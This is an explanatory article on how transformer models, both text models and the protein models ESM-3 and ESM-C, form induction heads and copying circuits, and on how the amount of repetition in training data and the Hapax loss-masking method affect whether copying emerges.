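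| Random sequences, identical copies | 20,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | About 14% of components |
| Natural proteins, identical copies | 5,317 | 99.0% | 99.4% | About 14% |
| Natural proteins, copies with substitutions | 17,939 | 79.0% | 79.7% | About 17% |

To find the circuit, Pomerants and colleagues compared an intact sequence with a corrupted one, in which they replaced every residue of the other copy with the amino acid that most readily takes its place in evolution, according to a standard table called BLOSUM62. If a component is important for retrieval, giving it the activity it has on the corrupted sequence should make the right residue less likely. They estimated this effect for every attention head and every feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time, using attribution patching, which approximates the effect of each swap from gradients.

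They then ranked the components and built larger and larger circuits from the top of the list. To test a circuit, they gave everything outside it its corrupted activity and calculated

faithfulness = (L_circuit − L_corrupted) / (L_intact − L_corrupted)

where each L is the average log probability of the right residue. For example, if the intact network scores −0.1, the fully corrupted one −3.1 and the circuit −0.5, its faithfulness is 2.6/3.0, or 87%. Pomerants and colleagues accepted the smallest circuit that scored above 85%.

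The 17% circuit in ESM-3 contains on average 158 of the model's 1,152 attention heads but nearly all of its feed-forward blocks, so it is less compact than it sounds. But within those blocks, about 3% of the neurons were enough to recover most of the performance. In ESM-C, the circuits for all three tasks needed about 25% of the components. The method also covers only successful retrieval, because Pomerants and colleagues left out sequences on which the models did poorly.

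The circuit for inexact copies also worked on both kinds of identical copy, but the circuits for identical copies did not fully work on inexact ones. Exact copying therefore seems to be an easy case of a more general matching process.

In ESM-3, 149 attention heads appeared in at least four of five repeated searches. Pomerants and colleagues grouped them by measures such as how consistently each head attends to a position a fixed distance away, how strongly it favours particular amino acids, and how much it attends to and copies from the aligned residue in the other copy of the repeat.

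| Group | What the heads attend to | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position heads | Residues a fixed number of places away | 99 | 62 |
| Amino-acid heads | Particular kinds of amino acid | 43 | 28 |
| Induction heads | The aligned residue in the other copy | 7 | 12 |

The three groups were clearly separate in ESM-3. In ESM-C, one of the two standard criteria favoured merging them into two, but Pomerants and colleagues kept three because they were easier to interpret. The induction heads stand out in both models. In ESM-3, they average 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines attention to the aligned residue with copying, while the other two groups average below 0.05.

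### From neighbouring residues to a prediction

Pomerants and colleagues propose that these parts work in three stages. In the early layers, position heads and feed-forward neurons build a description of each residue's surroundings. In the middle layers, induction heads use these descriptions to find the aligned residue and copy it. In the late layers, feed-forward blocks adjust the final probabilities.

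Part of the evidence for this order comes from patching the connections between components. In ESM-3, the input tokens have a strong direct effect on position heads (24.7 on the paper's scale) but hardly any on induction heads (0.8). Position heads have little direct effect on the output (2.6), whereas induction heads have a large one (40.9). This is what we would expect if position heads help find the match and induction heads then use it to produce the answer. ESM-C fits this order less well because its input also affects the induction heads directly.

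A second test, the logit lens, applies the network's final read-out step to the activity of earlier layers to show which residue each component makes more likely. Induction heads were the first group to make the correct residue more likely, in the middle layers, followed by the feed-forward blocks. Some neurons that respond to repeated segments made the correct residue less likely. In ESM-3, but not in ESM-C, the last feed-forward block also reduced the model's confidence.

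The protein circuit is therefore more complicated than one head feeding another. The feed-forward blocks affect the induction heads slightly more than the position heads do (2.0 against 1.6), so these blocks probably carry much of the information about neighbours. But the network still first records the context at each position, then matches one context with another.

### Copies that do not match exactly

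The circuit can tolerate mismatches because match scores add up. Suppose a head compares ten neighbours and each match adds 2 to the score. If half the neighbours have changed, the right place still scores 10. In a random sequence of residues, an unrelated place matches 0.5 neighbours on average, for an average score of 1. Softmax then gives the right place nearly 90% of the attention, even with about 200 competitors.

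Adding up matches in this way should make long repeats much more tolerant of change than short ones, and they are. When a quarter to a half of the positions differed, ESM-3 was right 45% of the time for repeats of up to 10 residues and 96% of the time for repeats of 26 or more. Pomerants and colleagues also took identical repeats from natural proteins and gradually mutated one copy, except for the residue the model needed to copy. The induction heads' contribution held steady at first, then dropped sharply at 30–40% substitutions for repeats of 10 residues, about 70% for 20 and 75–80% for 30.

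About six to eight unchanged residues remain in every case, even though those percentages are very different. The heads seem to need a certain number of matches rather than a certain percentage.

Insertions and deletions are harder, with accuracies of 42.9% for ESM-3 and 48.1% for ESM-C. This may be because a position head that reads three places to the right finds corresponding residues in the two copies only if nothing has been inserted in between. An insertion next to the hidden residue therefore misaligns the comparison on that whole side. More training on repeats with insertions and deletions might still produce heads that handle them.

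A network can also match things that are similar but not identical. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in the text model Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query-key part matches the vowel sound, while the output-value part copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a second mention of "Aunt" leads the same model to predict "Sally". When they removed the information that Sally is an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

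Some heads copy whole units of meaning. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that text models have separate induction heads for individual tokens and for whole words. With the token-level heads disabled, the models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied exactly. ESM-3 has neurons that respond similarly to amino acids that often replace each other, such as isoleucine and valine, which gives it a basis for matching inexact copies.

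### Which parts reflect the data?

Text and protein models both contain position heads, induction heads and neurons that respond inside repeats. Text and proteins have little in common as data, so this overlap is some evidence that attention favours a particular way of doing the lookup. The argument about layers also supports this, because a compact transformer with ordinary attention has to give each position information about its neighbours before matching anything.

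The amino-acid heads and similarity neurons must get their content from the proteins in the training set, since nothing marks isoleucine and valine as similar before training. Pomerants and colleagues used BLOSUM62 both to corrupt the sequences and to label the neurons, so the method could have produced this result by itself. When they repeated the search, shuffling the other copy instead, they recovered 73.5% of the neurons they had matched to biological groupings.

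A difference between the two protein models also suggests that training has an effect. Pomerants and colleagues found neurons that respond to glycine and proline, two amino acids that disrupt helices, in ESM-3 but not in ESM-C. They suggest that ESM-3 acquired these neurons through its additional training on structure and function, although the models differ in other ways too.

This division suggests that the architecture shapes how the lookup works and that the data determine which tokens count as similar. It doesn't settle whether architecture or training data explains why transformers detect repeats. Text and proteins both contain useful repeats, so training that rewards copying could have produced induction heads separately in models of each.

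### Why the circuit does not reveal its cause

Patching a trained model can show that it uses an induction head, but not why training produced one. The same circuit could form because training rewarded copying, because the model was learning something else, or because matching was already present in the random starting parameters. Disabling the head would impair retrieval in all three cases.

The circuit also depends on the network's other components. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports that models with a built-in copying component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but copied better. A model can evidently copy well with few induction heads. A model with none might retrieve in some other way, so an experiment on the cause of retrieval has to measure retrieval itself as well as the heads.

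## How common are repeats in text and in biological sequences?

The training-data explanation assumes that training data contain more repeats than expected by chance. Any long sequence with a limited vocabulary contains some accidental repeats, so the data must be compared with the same tokens after shuffling.

The result depends on the shuffling method. Shuffling across the whole training set keeps each token's overall frequency but removes any clustering of words in particular documents. Shuffling within one input keeps that input's tokens and changes only their order. Copying depends on order, so a training set in which words cluster strongly might still contain little to copy.

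### Words that recur

Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured how strongly words cluster in stories from the Associated Press. The method was to split each story in half and compare how often a word appeared in the second half overall with how often it did so when the first half also contained it. These are the results for four words in the stories from 1990:

| Word | Second halves containing it | The same, if the first half contains it | Ratio |
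|---|---|---|---|
| Noriega | 0.79% | 71% | 90 |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% | 37 |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 23 |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3 |

If words were scattered at random, each ratio would be about 1. "Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but "Kennedy" clusters far more because it belongs to particular topics. A lookup helps most with names like this, since general knowledge of English does little to predict them. But copying what followed a word earlier only helps a model if the same thing follows the word again.

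### Frequency and reliability

The two quantities that Aoyama and colleagues defined separate the opportunity from the profit. For an input s of |s| tokens, let c(w) be the number of times that token w occurs, and c(b) the number of times that b, a pair of adjacent tokens, occurs. Then

frequency = (1/|s|) Σ_w max(c(w) − 1, 0)

reliability = Σ_b max(c(b) − 1, 0) / Σ_w max(c(w) − 1, 0)

Their example is the ten-token input

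A B C D E F A B E F

A, B, E and F each occur a second time, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. The pairs AB and EF also occur a second time, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5. (The last F counts as an opportunity even though nothing follows it, which matters little in a long input.) Frequency times reliability is 0.2, the share of all tokens that complete a pair already seen.

Shuffling these ten tokens lowers the reliability but leaves the frequency at 0.4, because the frequency depends only on how often each token occurs. There are 12 possible pairs of two different tokens from A, B, E and F, and each has a 1 in 45 chance of occurring twice in a random order. The expected number of repeated pairs is 12/45, or about 0.27, which gives a reliability of about 0.07. The original order has more than seven times as many repeated pairs as a random order would have on average.

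Reliability can be high without any enrichment if the vocabulary is small. In a random protein of 200 residues, nearly every residue has occurred before, so the frequency is about 0.9. About 42 of the adjacent pairs repeat an earlier pair by chance, which gives a reliability of about 0.23. Copying is still useless in such a sequence, because the formula counts a success whenever the next token matches any earlier continuation. After ten occurrences of the residue K, there may be eight or nine different continuations, and nothing indicates which will come next. Frequency and reliability therefore suit text better than proteins, where a useful match has to be several residues long.

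In natural text, frequency and reliability both rise with the length of the input. Aoyama and colleagues cut English web text into chunks of different lengths and found that more than 95% of chunks of 4, 8 or 16 tokens contained no repeated pair. Chunks of 1,024 tokens without one are very rare. In their models, induction heads began to form at a length a little above 32 tokens, where they estimate that frequency is between 0.1 and 0.2 and reliability between 0.1 and 0.15. At those values, only 1–3% of tokens complete an earlier pair. Frequency keeps rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, while the rise in reliability slows.

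Some of this repetition comes from how tokenizers split text. If "Noriega" were a single token, a second mention would repeat that token but not necessarily a pair of tokens. If the tokenizer splits the name into "Nor", "ie" and "ga", every later mention repeats two pairs, whatever the surrounding words are. Splitting rare words therefore creates frequent, reliable repeats.

### One token in three

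Şahin and colleagues counted repeated pairs in the data for a full training run, which consisted of 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. Their models processed the data in inputs of 2,048 tokens, and 13.2 billion tokens, or 31.7%, completed a pair that had already occurred in the same input. This share equals frequency times reliability, and frequency can't exceed 1, so reliability in these data must be at least 0.317.

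Repeated pairs seem to be much more common in text than they would be by chance. Şahin and colleagues give no shuffled baseline for their 31.7%, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Word frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. If 50,000 kinds of token followed this law exactly and came in random order, about 5.5% of the tokens in an input of 2,048 would complete an earlier pair. The true shuffled baseline for the Pile would differ somewhat, but it is unlikely to reach 31.7%.

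Copying may be useful for fewer than a third of all tokens. Some of the repeated pairs are stock combinations such as "of the", which a model can learn from the training set and predict without copying from the input. Others begin with a token like "the", which may have been followed by dozens of different tokens in the same input. A better baseline would keep the usual frequency of every pair and remove only its connection to the particular document.

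The count also leaves out near-repeats. For example, "National" with a space in front of it is a different token from "National" without one, although copying one could help predict the other. When Şahin and colleagues counted pairs of similar tokens as matches, the share rose to 52.5%. However, their similarity threshold of 0.3 was loose (the two forms of "National" score 0.84), so many of the additional matches may have little to do with copying.

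### Repeats within proteins

Estimates of how many proteins contain repeats vary widely. *A Census of Protein Repeats* (Marcotte, Pellegrini et al., 1999) found duplicated segments in 14% of known proteins, and three times as often in eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) as in bacteria and other prokaryotes. *A New Census of Protein Tandem Repeats* (Delucchi, Schaper et al., 2020) searched the curated database Swiss-Prot for tandem repeats, whose copies are adjacent, and found many more.

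| Source of the proteins | Share with at least one tandem repeat |
|---|---|
| Humans | 68.8% |
| Fruit flies | 60.8% |
| All eukaryotes | 50.9% |
| Viruses | 43.6% |
| The bacterium *E. coli* | 28% |

The abstract of the newer census gives 50.9% as the share for all proteins, but this can't be right because every other major group has a lower share than the eukaryotes.

Delucchi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two censuses mainly to better detection. Their method accepts a possible repeat only if its units are more alike than unrelated sequences would be, at a 1% significance level, so few of the results should be due to chance resemblance. But a repeat can pass this test even when its copies have diverged so far that one is little help in predicting the other. Copying would probably help a model noticeably in well under half of proteins.

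For training, the share of residues in repeats matters more than the share of proteins that contain repeats, because the loss is an average over residues. Tandem repeats cover 9.1% of the residues in Swiss-Prot. This figure excludes repeats whose copies are further apart, which a transformer could also use.

Some tandem repeats are runs of a single amino acid. Delucchi and colleagues found that, for several amino acids, long runs are more common than expected in random sequences with the same amino-acid frequencies. In eukaryotes, some runs of glutamine exceed 50 residues. These runs are weak evidence for the training-data explanation, because a model can learn that a run of glutamine tends to continue without learning to find a matching place elsewhere in the sequence.

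Longer repeats often begin with an error in copying DNA. Two similar chromosomes line up wrongly and exchange unequal pieces, so one ends up with two copies of a segment. Pomerants and colleagues explain that further copies then arise more easily, because the identical segments make another misalignment more likely. This process can duplicate almost any segment, and that variety should favour a general lookup over memorised motifs.

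Natural repeats also visibly affect trained models. When Kantroo and colleagues looked through the protein domains with the lowest ESM2 pseudo-perplexity, between 1 and 1.5, they noticed that many consisted of repeated motifs.

### Genomes and RNA

Repetitive DNA makes up about half of the human genome, but a model can copy from one repeat to another only if it reads both at once. Much of this DNA consists of mobile elements, which have copied themselves throughout the chromosomes. The most numerous, called Alu, is about 300 letters long and occurs more than a million times, or roughly once every 3,000 letters. A model that reads 1,000 letters at a time would seldom see two copies together, while one that reads 100,000 would typically see about thirty. Copying could therefore improve predictions a lot for one model and hardly at all for another trained on the same genome.

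Kantroo and colleagues did not measure the share of RNA nucleotides in hairpins, which would be the relevant figure here. It would also need a baseline, since short hairpins are common by chance. A random RNA of 100 letters contains, on average, about four pairs of five-letter stretches that could form the two arms of a hairpin. For ten-letter arms, the expected number is about 0.003. Long arms would therefore be much better evidence than short ones that hairpins are more common than chance would predict.

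### Repeats and duplicates

Repeats occur within one input, while duplicates usually lie in separate inputs, so the two encourage different kinds of learning. If a training set contains the same article 100 times, each time in a separate input, the model can't look up the earlier copies because attention doesn't reach across inputs, but it can lower its loss by memorising the article. If an article occurs only once but uses the same unusual phrase five times, the model can lower its loss by looking up the earlier uses of the phrase. The model can look up an earlier copy of a whole document only when both copies are in the same input, which can happen because developers often join short documents together.

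Duplicates in training data may even make models worse at retrieval. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that text models became worse at copying when their training data contained many duplicates. A plausible reason is that a model gains little from retrieving a passage from the context if it has already memorised it.

The curators of UniRef50 remove near-duplicate proteins but leave repeats within a protein, because they compare only whole proteins. If a hundred related proteins all contain the same segment twice, the one that remains still contains it twice. Pomerants and colleagues collected thousands of natural repeats from UniRef50, but their collection doesn't measure how common repeats are, because they discarded very short or long repeats and proteins with more than two copies, and sampled the inexact repeats to balance different degrees of similarity.

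Removing similar proteins can raise or lower the overall share of repeats. If large families of similar proteins are rich in repeats, reducing each family to one member lowers the share. The 9.1% figure for Swiss-Prot is therefore only a rough guide to the share in the data used to train ESM2 or CARP.

### How much loss does copying save?

Rates like these make it possible to estimate the copying reward. Suppose that a share f of tokens have an earlier match, and that the token after the match is the right answer with probability r. Without a lookup, the model gives that token its usual probability, q. With one, the best it can do is raise the probability to r and scale down all the others to make room. When the copied token is right, this lowers the loss by ln(r/q). When it is wrong, the loss rises by ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)). On average,

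loss saved per token = f × [ r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)) ]

For text with the rates of the ten-token example, f is 0.4 and r is 0.5. If q is 0.01, copying saves

0.4 × [ 0.5 ln 50 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) ] = 0.4 × 1.61 = 0.65 per token

The table compares this with other cases. The values of q and the value of r for proteins are assumptions. For proteins, f is the share of residues in tandem repeats.

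| Data | f | r | q | Loss saved per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with the rates of the example | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Text in inputs of slightly more than 32 tokens | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Proteins, exact repeats | 0.091 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Proteins, repeats with half the residues changed | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Random amino acids | any | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

From the first row to the second, f falls by a factor of less than 3 and r by a factor of about 4, but the reward falls by a factor of more than 20. The reward is zero whenever r equals q, no matter how often tokens recur.

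In practice, the reward in text is probably below 1.06 per token. Şahin and colleagues trained one model with the 31.7% of tokens excluded from the training loss, and another with equally many tokens excluded at random. After 5,000 steps, the first model's validation loss was 1.06 per token higher. This difference overstates the reward, because the first model also wasn't trained to predict the excluded tokens in other ways.

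For proteins, a 0.08 reduction in average loss is about the size of the gap between CARP and ESM-1b. But the reduction is concentrated in a small share of residues. Within the half-changed repeats it is 0.83 per residue, more than a quarter of the loss of a blind guess, so training could still strongly favor a lookup there.

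## How much repetition does a model need before it learns to copy?

Frequency and reliability roughly indicate how much a model gains by copying, but not how large that gain must be before training produces a lookup. To find out, Aoyama and colleagues trained many small text models on data with different amounts of repetition and checked each for induction heads. Most had two layers with eight attention heads each, and all were trained on 1 billion tokens. Their main measure was the highest prefix-matching score among a model's heads.

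### Repetition in ordinary text

Aoyama and colleagues varied the amount of repetition by choosing which passages the model saw, because deleting repeated pairs from a passage would leave broken sentences. They cut English web text into chunks of 64 tokens, then chose chunks so that a set percentage contained at least one repeated pair. They kept the batch size (chunks per training update) and the context size (chunk length) the same.

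When more chunks contained repeated pairs, induction heads were stronger. Their scores rose faster once they began to rise, and ended higher. No induction head formed at the lowest setting, where 30% of chunks contained repeated pairs. That is very little repetition. If each of those chunks had two repeated pairs, fewer than 1% of all tokens would complete a repeat. The other 70% of chunks also discouraged copying, because tokens still recurred in them but were never followed by the same token as before.

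The heads tended to begin forming earlier when the training data contained more repetition (rank correlation −0.64), but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), with too few models to rule out chance.

### When the heads appear

Batch size and context size had a much clearer effect on timing. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, including six from the public Pythia family. If B is the number of sequences per update and C is the number of tokens in each, heads begin to form after U updates, where

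U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

Take B = 16 and C = 1,024. The numerator is about 574,000, B^0.37 is 2.79 and C^0.62 is 73.5, so

U = 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5) ≈ 2,800 updates

Each update covers 16,384 tokens, so the total is about 46 million tokens, or less than 5% of the training run. Three actual runs at this setting averaged about 3,200 updates. The number of parameters made no measurable difference.

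Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed for the heads to form by about 23% but increases the number of tokens needed by 55%.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy because both numbers include B × C. In a fairer test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of updates for models left out of the fit.

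The formula is also a poor guide to when copying becomes dependable. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested 12-layer models on a harder task. The input contained 50 random sequences of about 18 tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and the model had to supply the remaining six. Accuracy rose after about 38,000 updates whether the batch size was 32, 64 or 128, although the formula predicts 40% fewer updates at 128 than at 32. A higher learning rate made copying emerge earlier, but the formula has no term for learning rate. Finding one passage among 50 evidently takes much more training than forming a first induction head.

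### Why reliability matters more than frequency

The percentage of chunks with a repeated pair is a crude measure, since a chunk counts the same whether it has one such pair or ten. For finer control, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text by counting how often each token follows every other token in web text and sampling new sequences from those probabilities. They then set the frequency and reliability in the second half of each 64-token input. They trained 60 models, with frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

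The models with strong induction heads were separated from those without by a boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

On this line, the fitted prefix-matching score is 0.5, meaning the best head puts half its attention on the right token. At a frequency of 0.1, the last term is 2.39, so the required reliability is 0.156 × 2.39 ≈ 0.37. At a frequency of 0.9, the last term is 1.04 and the required reliability is 0.16. Raising the frequency ninefold reduces the required reliability by just over half.

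The number of repeated pairs can't explain this pattern. Heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, even though 9% of tokens completed a pair in both cases.

The copying reward suggests a reason. Frequency only multiplies the reward, whereas reliability has to exceed q, the probability that the model would give the copied token without a lookup. Pairs such as "of the" are common everywhere, so the average q in these data could plausibly be about 0.1. A reliability of 0.1 would then earn nothing however often tokens recurred, and no heads formed at that reliability at any frequency. Applying the formula for the reward along the boundary gives:

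| Frequency | Reliability needed | Tokens that complete a pair | Loss saved per token if q is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.9% | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.7% | 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 15% | 0.017 |

Along the boundary, the share of tokens that complete a pair varies by a factor of 16, but the reward hardly changes, so the boundary may be where copying starts to save about 0.02 per token. This depends on the guess for q. If q were 0.01, the reward along the boundary would range from 0.04 to 0.28.

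### Ordinary text falls below the boundary

The boundary does not carry over to ordinary text. In 64-token chunks of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07, which is below their rough estimate of 0.1 to 0.15 for the length at which heads start to form. At that frequency, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.30, yet heads did form in models trained on ordinary text in 64-token inputs, after about 20,000 updates. Inputs of 1,024 tokens also fall below the boundary, with a frequency of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.14 where 0.21 is needed. The artificial text had repeats only in its second half, which explains part of the gap but not all of it.

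A likely explanation is that repetition in real text is uneven. Aoyama and colleagues applied the same repetition rates to every token in their artificial text, whereas real repeats are concentrated in names and technical terms. Suppose that one in ten recurring tokens belongs to a name, that copying is right half the time for those tokens, and that q is 0.01 for them. Copying those tokens alone would save

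0.017 × 1.61 ≈ 0.03 per token

That is slightly more than the reward along the boundary. A model trained on real text can learn to copy only where copying improves its predictions, so average reliability understates what it can gain.

### Is repetition necessary, and is it enough?

Aoyama and colleagues also built artificial languages of 10,000 tokens to find out which other properties of the data matter. They varied whether each token depended on the one before it, whether tokens formed categories with similar continuations, and how unequal token frequencies were. They then imposed different rates of repetition.

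| Frequency and reliability | Each token depends on the one before | Tokens otherwise independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | No induction heads | No induction heads |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only with categories and frequencies that follow Zipf's law | No induction heads |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | Induction heads in every language | No head with a high prefix-matching score, but partial copying by other measures |

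Induction heads never formed at the lowest rate of repetition, whatever the other properties were. Together with the results from ordinary text, this is good evidence that small models need some useful repetition to form these heads within a billion tokens, as the training-data explanation predicts.

The evidence that repetition is necessary has two weaknesses. First, low repetition might only delay the heads, since their scores rose more slowly in data with fewer repeats and every run stopped at a billion tokens. Second, the low-reliability data discouraged copying. To set the reliability at 0.1, Aoyama and colleagues excluded all earlier continuations 90% of the time, so common pairs recurred less often than they normally would. This might suppress a lookup that would otherwise have emerged as a by-product of other learning. Excluding copyable tokens from the loss avoids the second problem,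 because it removes the reward for copying without adding a penalty.

Repetition alone is not sufficient to produce induction heads, because even the highest rate did not lead to a high prefix-matching score when tokens were otherwise independent. But some heads in those models did make the correct token more likely, and the models did better at completing repeated random sequences. They may have learned to retrieve tokens by another mechanism, which Aoyama and colleagues could not identify. These models are therefore poor evidence that repetition is insufficient for retrieval.

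The tokens were "independent" only in that Aoyama and colleagues drew each one without regard to its predecessor before adding repeats. Once they had added the repeats, what had followed a token earlier predicted what would follow it next, so copying was worthwhile.

### Competition with memorisation

Repetition may also fail to teach a model to look up answers in its input, because the model can memorise them instead. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, before anyone had measured frequency and reliability in text. They trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each input had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth for the model to label. In "bursty" inputs, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could find it and copy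 its label. But every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also succeed by memorising the labels.

Chan and colleagues distinguished the two strategies by testing the models on unfamiliar characters whose labels changed at random from one input to the next. Only lookup can solve this test. The models relied more on lookup and less on memory when more of the training inputs were bursty. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, because each character then appeared less often and was harder to memorise. Lookup emerged only when the data was bursty and contained many characters. Most models used one strategy at the expense of the other, but when character frequencies followed Zipf's law, a model could memorise the common characters and use lookup for unfamiliar ones.

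Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read the input one item at a time and carry forward a summary of it. They tested a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a type designed to remember for longer, each with 2 and with 12 layers. They ran each version with 15 learning-rate settings, and none did better than chance on the unfamiliar characters. The 12-layer LSTM had about a quarter fewer parameters than the transformer, but this is unlikely to explain a complete failure. Of the models tested on this task, only transformers trained on bursty data learned a lookup.

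*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced the effects of the data in a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers and a classifier on top. Reddy suggests that lookup and memorisation develop independently, at different speeds, until one brings the loss close to zero and leaves little to gain from the other. More bursts speed up lookup, and more characters slow down memorisation. This network always ended up memorising if some training inputs contained no match, because lookup doesn't work on those. Chan and colleagues did get lookup when 10% of inputs had no match, though in some of their models memorisation later replaced it.

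### A reward that training fails to find

Reddy also found that training can fail to produce the lookup even when the data make it useful. The standard task had 32 possible labels, eight of which appeared in each input. The network first learned to guess one of those eight, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. This guessing requires no matching, but it trains the classifier to use the labels that attention passes on. The two attention patterns of an induction head then formed abruptly.

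Reddy removed this intermediate step by using only eight labels and putting all of them in every input, so guessing a label from the input no longer helped. In a simplified version of the network, only two of six runs learned the lookup, and the other four settled on a worse solution. The full network was also unreliable under these conditions.

Real text lets a model learn to copy in stages. A word that has appeared once is much more likely to appear again, as Church's counts of names in news stories suggest, so a model can improve its predictions by favouring recent words before it learns which one comes next. An artificial training set with copyable passages but without this clustering of repeated words could make the lookup harder to learn, even if copying, once learned, improved predictions just as much.

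### Why longer inputs help in one experiment and hurt in another

According to the timing formula, longer inputs lead to induction heads after fewer updates. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found the opposite. They trained four-layer transformers on lists of pairs followed by a single token. For example, after

K R D W A M D

the right answer is W, because W followed D earlier. The training time grew in proportion to the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25, so a list twice as long took nearly five times as many updates.

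Zucchet and colleagues found that models learned up to four times faster when the final token appeared several times in the list, and up to twice as fast when the same few tokens were often the final one across different lists. They measured both gains on lists without repetition, so the models had learned something general. But too much repetition within a list taught models the shortcut of choosing the most frequent answer in the list. This works when the final token's pair appears several times, but fails when every pair appears once.

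A simplified model explains why length slows learning. Suppose that a network must find the relevant token among L tokens and also learn how to turn it into an answer. Let w measure how well the output layer does the second job, and let a be the amount by which the relevant token's attention score exceeds the others. Both start at 0, and early in training

dw/dt = λ(1 + a) and da/dt = λw, where λ = m / (L√d)

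Here m is the number of times that the relevant token appears and d is the number of entries in each token's vector. The solution is

w = sinh(λt) and a = cosh(λt) − 1

At first w grows like λt, while a grows only like (λt)²/2. Attention can't improve until the output layer has begun to work, but the output layer learns slowly because attention is still spread evenly and the relevant token supplies only a fraction m/L of its input. Each then speeds up the other's learning, which is why the ability appears suddenly after a long plateau. The time scale is proportional to L/m. In real transformers the exact powers differ, but learning still takes longer with a larger L and less time with a larger m.

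The two experiments differ in what a longer input adds. In the task with pairs, the model makes one prediction per list, so a longer list adds only wrong places to look. A text model predicts every token, so doubling the input length doubles the number of predictions per update. Longer inputs also contain more repetition. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the share of tokens that complete an earlier pair rises from about 1% in 64-token inputs to about 6% in 1,024-token inputs.

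The timing formula can separate the effect of context length from the effect of seeing more tokens. Doubling the context size while halving the batch size keeps the number of tokens per update the same, and the formula predicts that the heads will then appear after 16% fewer updates. The extra repetition therefore seems to outweigh the extra difficulty, but only slightly. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to six of the settings, with three random seeds each, the exponents changed and the predicted reduction fell to about 8%.

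In both experiments, the heads take more tokens to form when inputs are longer. With a batch size of 16, the formula predicts that increasing the context from 64 to 1,024 tokens makes the heads form after fewer updates (about 2,800 instead of 15,600) but more tokens (about 46 million instead of 16 million).

Aoyama and colleagues also saw signs that very long inputs can increase the number of updates needed before the heads form, in models with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. They suggest that the benefits of extra tokens and repeats level off while the search keeps getting harder, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the formula will predict the heads too early for models trained on much longer inputs.

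## What happens when copying is no longer rewarded in training?

Aoyama and colleagues varied how much repetition a model saw by changing its training text, and their low-reliability text discouraged copying. Şahin and colleagues kept the text the same and changed which tokens counted towards the loss. They call their method Hapax, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

Under Hapax, a token does not count if it has already followed the same predecessor earlier in the input. The loss leaves out position j whenever some earlier position i has

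(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

and averages −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the positions that remain. The omitted tokens stay in the input, so the model still reads them and can attend to them, but predicting them well no longer lowers its loss.

Take again the ten-token example of Aoyama and colleagues:

A B C D E F A B E F

The rule leaves out the second B and the second F because each completes a repeated pair. The second A and the second E still count because the pairs FA and BE are new.

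### How much copying disappears

Şahin and colleagues trained a normal model and a Hapax model, each with 1 billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile. Both models used the architecture and settings of the Pythia family, started from the same random parameters and trained for 19,900 steps. For the Hapax model, they left 31.7% of the tokens out of the loss. To test copying, they made 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24 tokens of each, and had the models predict the 25th.

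By the end of training, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate than the normal model. A stricter version, which also left out tokens that completed a pair merely similar to an earlier one, was 89% less accurate.

To test whether training on fewer tokens was enough to impair copying, Şahin and colleagues trained a control model with equally many tokens left out at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model was 93.5% accurate, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. Leaving out nearly a third of the tokens therefore barely affected copying unless they were the tokens that copying would predict.

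The stricter version had no such control, and it got worse at more than copying. On 34 tasks that require a new answer, it averaged 10.9%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model and 19.5% for the Hapax model. The 66% fall is therefore better evidence about copying than the 89% fall.

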